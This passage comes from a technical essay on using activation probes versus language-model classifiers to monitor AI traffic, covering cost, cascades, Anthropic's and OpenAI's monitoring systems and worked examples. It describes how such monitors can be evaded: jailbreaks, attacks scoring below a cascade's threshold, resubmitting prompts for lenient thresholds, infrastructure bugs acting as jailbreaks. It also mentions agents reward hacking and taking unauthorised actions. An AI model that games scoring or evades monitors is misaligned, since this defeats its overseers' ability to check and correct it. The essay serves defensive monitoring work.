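Even the network needs about 9,500 times fewer operations than the small language model, and the linear probe needs almost a million times fewer.

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar comparison for a linear probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B. They assume 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, which gives 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for Gemma 3 4B. Those dimensions appear to be wrong, since Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and activations of 5,376 numbers. With these dimensions, the probe would need about 667,000 operations per token. Gemma 3 4B would then need 12,000 times as many operations as the probe instead of 21,000, which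 doesn't change the conclusion.

On a 1,000-token text, a mean probe uses 8.2 million operations, while a last-token probe uses 8,192. A guarded model with 8 billion parameters already uses 16 trillion operations to process that text, so the difference between the probes is about 0.00005% of the model's computation.

Operation counts can badly understate the time a probe takes. Meyoyan and Del Corro's scoring gate slowed Llama-3.2-3B by 19%, although it added only about 0.003% to the model's arithmetic. Most of the extra time was probably spent moving activations and starting many small calculations, which better software could reduce. Timing a probe on the real serving system is therefore worthwhile.

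Caching causes another problem for multi-token probes. When a user sends a second message, many services reuse the stored attention keys and values from the earlier conversation, so they don't recompute activations for those tokens. If a probe uses those activations, the service has to save the probe's running totals along with the cache. The totals are only a few numbers, but if the software loses them, the probe's score will reflect only the latest message. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

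### Delay and upkeep

A probe can score each token while the model is writing. A separate classifier's score arrives later, by at least the time it takes to run its own model once, as Cunningham and colleagues noted in 2025. The difference is smaller for prompts, because a small classifier can read the prompt at the same time as the main model and finish first. Detectors that append a question to the prompt still add a delay.

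Probes need more upkeep than separate classifiers. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and a new model arranges its activations differently. Anthropic's experiments used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards. After such a change, the builder has to run the training texts through the new model, retrain the probe and set its threshold again. The builder should therefore keep the texts and labels, since the old activations can't be reused. A classifier that reads text can stay in place but still needs retesting, because the new model may write differently.

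Probes that read many tokens therefore need extra resources mostly during development, and only if they learn from separate tokens. A linear mean probe needs about the same resources as a last-token probe at every stage, so saving resources is no reason to choose the last token over the mean.

### Cascades with two thresholds

An operator can use a probe and a language model together in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little compute handles the easy cases and passes the rest to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, whose first stage quickly rejected most of the negative examples.

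Their own cascade uses two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the answer is "no".
- If it is at or above the upper threshold, the answer is "yes".
- If it falls between them, a language model reads the text and decides.

A cascade can make fewer errors than either of its parts. Suppose a probe and a language model both classify 10,000 texts, with these errors:

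| Probe's score | Texts | Probe's errors | Language model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 5 | 20 |
| Middle | 500 | 120 | 30 |
| High | 500 | 10 | 25 |

The probe alone makes 135 errors and the language model alone makes 75. If the language model classifies only the middle group, which is 5% of the texts, the total is 5 + 30 + 10 = 45 errors. The gain depends on the probe being more accurate than the language model at both ends, so it disappears if the probe is confidently wrong.

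To set the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a policy that sends every text to the language model. They sort the texts by probe score and switch them to the probe in groups, working inward from both ends. The probe's answer is "no" for the lowest scores and "yes" for the highest. Each text switched to the probe saves one call to the language model and may change the error. Decisions at one end don't affect the other, so the next group to switch is always the one that adds the least error per call saved.

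An operator might have to choose at random between two pairs of thresholds to meet an exact budget. Attackers could exploit this by resubmitting a prompt until they got the more lenient pair. The policy with the lowest error never requires this random choice.

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of their rolling attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The paper's main chart gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8%, but an appendix gives about 3%, and both numbers are still in the fourth version. If every call cost the same, sending 8% to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash for everything, and sending 3% would cost about a thirty-third. The one-fiftieth figure may describe a cheaper cascade that only just beats Flash, and the 8% figure the cascade with the lowest error. For budgeting, 8%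 is the safer assumption.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Most error bars overlap. The paper says in one place that the thresholds came from validation data, and in another that the results come from trying thresholds and plotting the outcome on test data. The second method would overstate the cascade's performance.

A cheap first stage also limits what the second stage can catch, because an attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the language model. The 2025 Anthropic study raises this concern about its own cascades, which used a single threshold. Their cost is

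total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless texts that the first stage passes on. Suppose the second stage costs as much as the main model and the budget is 5% of the main model's computation. With the study's illustrative costs, a probe that smooths token scores uses 0.1% and can pass on 4.9% of texts. A probe with an appended question uses 3% and can pass on only 2%. The two were about equally accurate by themselves, but the smoothed probe made the better first stage because it left more of the budget for the second.

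### Anthropic's production system

In the first version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues describe a cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes it. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

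With a probe logit of 4 and a classifier logit of −6, the final logit is 2.2 − 2.7 = −0.5. The classifier can reverse the probe's result only if its logit is far enough in the opposite direction.

Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with attackers, the Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with those of a second language-model classifier. Combining the Haiku classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining it with the second language-model classifier. By itself, the probe was almost as good at stopping attacks as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions, which matters less when a flag leads only to a second check.

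Anthropic ran the system on production traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second-stage classifier, which cleared about 99% of them. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

The table compares it with Anthropic's earlier systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

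| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Screening with a probe takes about an eighth of the compute of the older cascade of two language models. If running the Haiku classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the older cascade took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, because it screened everything with a model a third of that size and passed on about 10%. The probe itself uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of 0.055 units.

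The evidence that the probe also made the system safer is weak. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the system with the probe, compared with five in 569,000 against the cascade of two language models. If the two systems were equally safe, attackers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The probe clearly saved computation, and there is no sign that it reduced safety.

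Other descriptions of the work give different figures. The ICLR abstract by Cunningham and colleagues reports a 5.4-fold saving and a refusal rate of 0.036%, which match the cascade of two language models. The abstract presents probes as a separate exploration. Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that refusals fell by 87% and that the new system would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The 87% is relative to the 0.38% refusal rate published for the original system. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

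### When a language model is the better classifier

Josh Engels, one of the authors of the Gemini paper, thinks that most classification tasks call for a language model and not a probe. Writing in a personal capacity, he makes four exceptions:

- **Efficiency:** a probe is extremely cheap and fast when it reads the model that is already handling the text.
- **Safety:** a model's own account may be untrustworthy on matters such as deception or whether it recognises a test.
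- **Elicitation:** the model may have the relevant knowledge when no one can find a prompt that gets it out, and labelled examples can then show what the builder wants.
- **Calibration:** a probe may give better probabilities than the model does when asked how confident it is.

The results for high-stakes conversations and cyberattacks fit his general view. At a 1% false positive rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best language-model monitor detected more high-stakes conversations than their best probe, and prompted Flash had a lower test error than any of Kramár and colleagues' probes. Anthropic's probe came closer to matching its language-model classifier, but it was trained on far more data than most builders can get.

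The efficiency exception applies only when a model is already processing the texts. Otherwise, the builder has to run one just to get the activations, and running an 8-billion-parameter model for a probe takes almost as much compute as asking the same model for a one-word verdict.

The compute needed for language-model checks is also falling. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. The system adds a short instruction to the cached conversation, and Claude writes a report with the type of harm, a priority score and a one-sentence explanation. If the instruction and report together take 100 tokens, checking a 10,000-token conversation adds about 1% to the number of tokens processed.

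With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how much harm both missed. The check also runs after the response, so it can't stop the response partway through. And it relies on the model to assess its own conversation honestly, which is the situation Engels's safety exception covers.

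### Who uses probes

Anthropic uses probes to monitor how its models are used, according to summaries of two of its 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. *Section 3*, which summarizes the cybersecurity part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, says that probes monitor three categories of use. The security company NeuralTrust's summary of the Claude Opus 5 card describes a probe that screens all traffic for cyber misuse and sends flagged conversations to a language-model classifier.

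Kramár and colleagues' work informed Google DeepMind's probes in Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. This system looks for misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models, such as unauthorised actions.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This sample can be used to estimate how many problems the probes miss. If it contained three real problems, the probes would have missed about 60 in total.

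OpenAI also skips the probes for some of its most sensitive work, including internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. It sends that traffic straight to the model-based reviewer at the end of each turn. The article attributes this to the "sensitivity of the probes", which may mean that they raise too many false alarms on this traffic.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Estimate how much text needs checking, and what it would cost for a language model to read all of it. If that is affordable and the model's judgement is trustworthy, use the language model.
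2. Otherwise, check whether a model whose activations are accessible already processes the text. If none does, a probe saves little.
3. Train linear probes on the last token and on the mean. Choose between them on texts that resemble real traffic.
4. If the evidence can be a short passage in a long text, try a moving average or rolling attention. If the detector has to act while the model is writing, train it to score every token.
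5. Add attention heads or a small network only if there is enough varied data to train them and they catch more cases at the operator's false positive rate.
6. If some mistakes are too costly to leave to the probe, send its uncertain cases to a language model, along with a random sample of the cases it clears.

### Two hundred labelled short reviews

Suppose a restaurant chain has 200 reviews, half labelled as complaints, and wants to sort another 10,000 each month. At 130 tokens per review, that is only 1.3 million tokens a month, and no model is processing the reviews yet. The chain should therefore ask a language model to sort them, which ends the procedure at its first step.

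The 200 labels are then more useful for testing than for training. If the model gets 190 right, its true accuracy is probably between 91% and 97%. If 150 of the reviews were used to train a probe, testing on the remaining 50 would widen that range to about 14 percentage points. Even all 200 are too few to confirm a false positive rate of 1%. If none of the 100 reviews without complaints set off the detector, the true rate could still be 3%.

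A probe makes sense if the chain's idea of a complaint is hard to put into words, which is Engels's elicitation case. When there is computation to spare, Tillman and Mossing recommend adding a question and probing after it, because this needs fewer labelled examples. When computation is more limited, they suggest a probe on sparse autoencoder features instead. That seems a poor choice here, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes rarely beat ordinary ones in tests that included scarce data.

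The chain could compare the last token, the mean and the last token after a question by cross-validation, with a strong penalty on large weights. If they perform equally well, the mean is a sensible default, since it did best with little data in McKenzie and colleagues' tests. Storing all the tokens of 200 reviews takes only about 210 megabytes, but 200 examples are too few to train an attention probe or a small network.

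### Live monitoring of long coding sessions

Now suppose a company runs a coding agent for 10,000 sessions a day, each 200,000 tokens long, and wants to stop users from getting help with cyberattacks. A probe is worth building here because it can reuse the activations the agent already computes for these two billion tokens. A separate language model would have to read them all, and without caching it would read many of them repeatedly. If it reread a session from the start after each of 100 turns, it would process 10 million tokens for that session.

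Because the detector has to score every token, a good starting point is a linear probe with an exponential moving average, trained on whole-session labels with Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss. Rolling attention is the natural alternative, because it did well on prompts full of code. One layer's activations for 1,000 training sessions would take up 1.6 terabytes, so the company should either recompute them during training or store their average over each block of 16 tokens, which would take up about 100 gigabytes.

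Choosing the threshold requires full-length harmless sessions, including ordinary security work. The moving-average probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged most harmless multi-turn conversations about security, though it was trained with a different loss. Longer sessions are also more likely to contain a false alarm. If harmless code triggers one every 100,000 tokens on average, 86% of full-length sessions will have at least one.

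An alarm should therefore bring in a second classifier instead of ending the session. If each alarm sends 5,000 tokens to a language model and a session has two alarms, the model reads 5% of the traffic. But a short excerpt can miss an attack whose pieces are spread across many files. Self-assessment avoids this problem because the whole session is already in the cache. It suits this company, which is worried about its users, but a company worried about the agent itself should use a different model as the judge.

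Probes may still help to catch an agent's own misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking as it happens. In reward hacking, a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so a buyer should repeat the test on its own sessions.

Attacks that build up slowly need a separate check, because even rolling attention misses many of them, and some of those would never reach the second stage. The company could have a language model review a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm. The model could also review the riskiest customers' sessions at the end of every turn, as OpenAI does with internal Codex traffic. If the company had only a few hundred sessions a day, the model could review all of them at the end of every turn, and the company could do without the probe.
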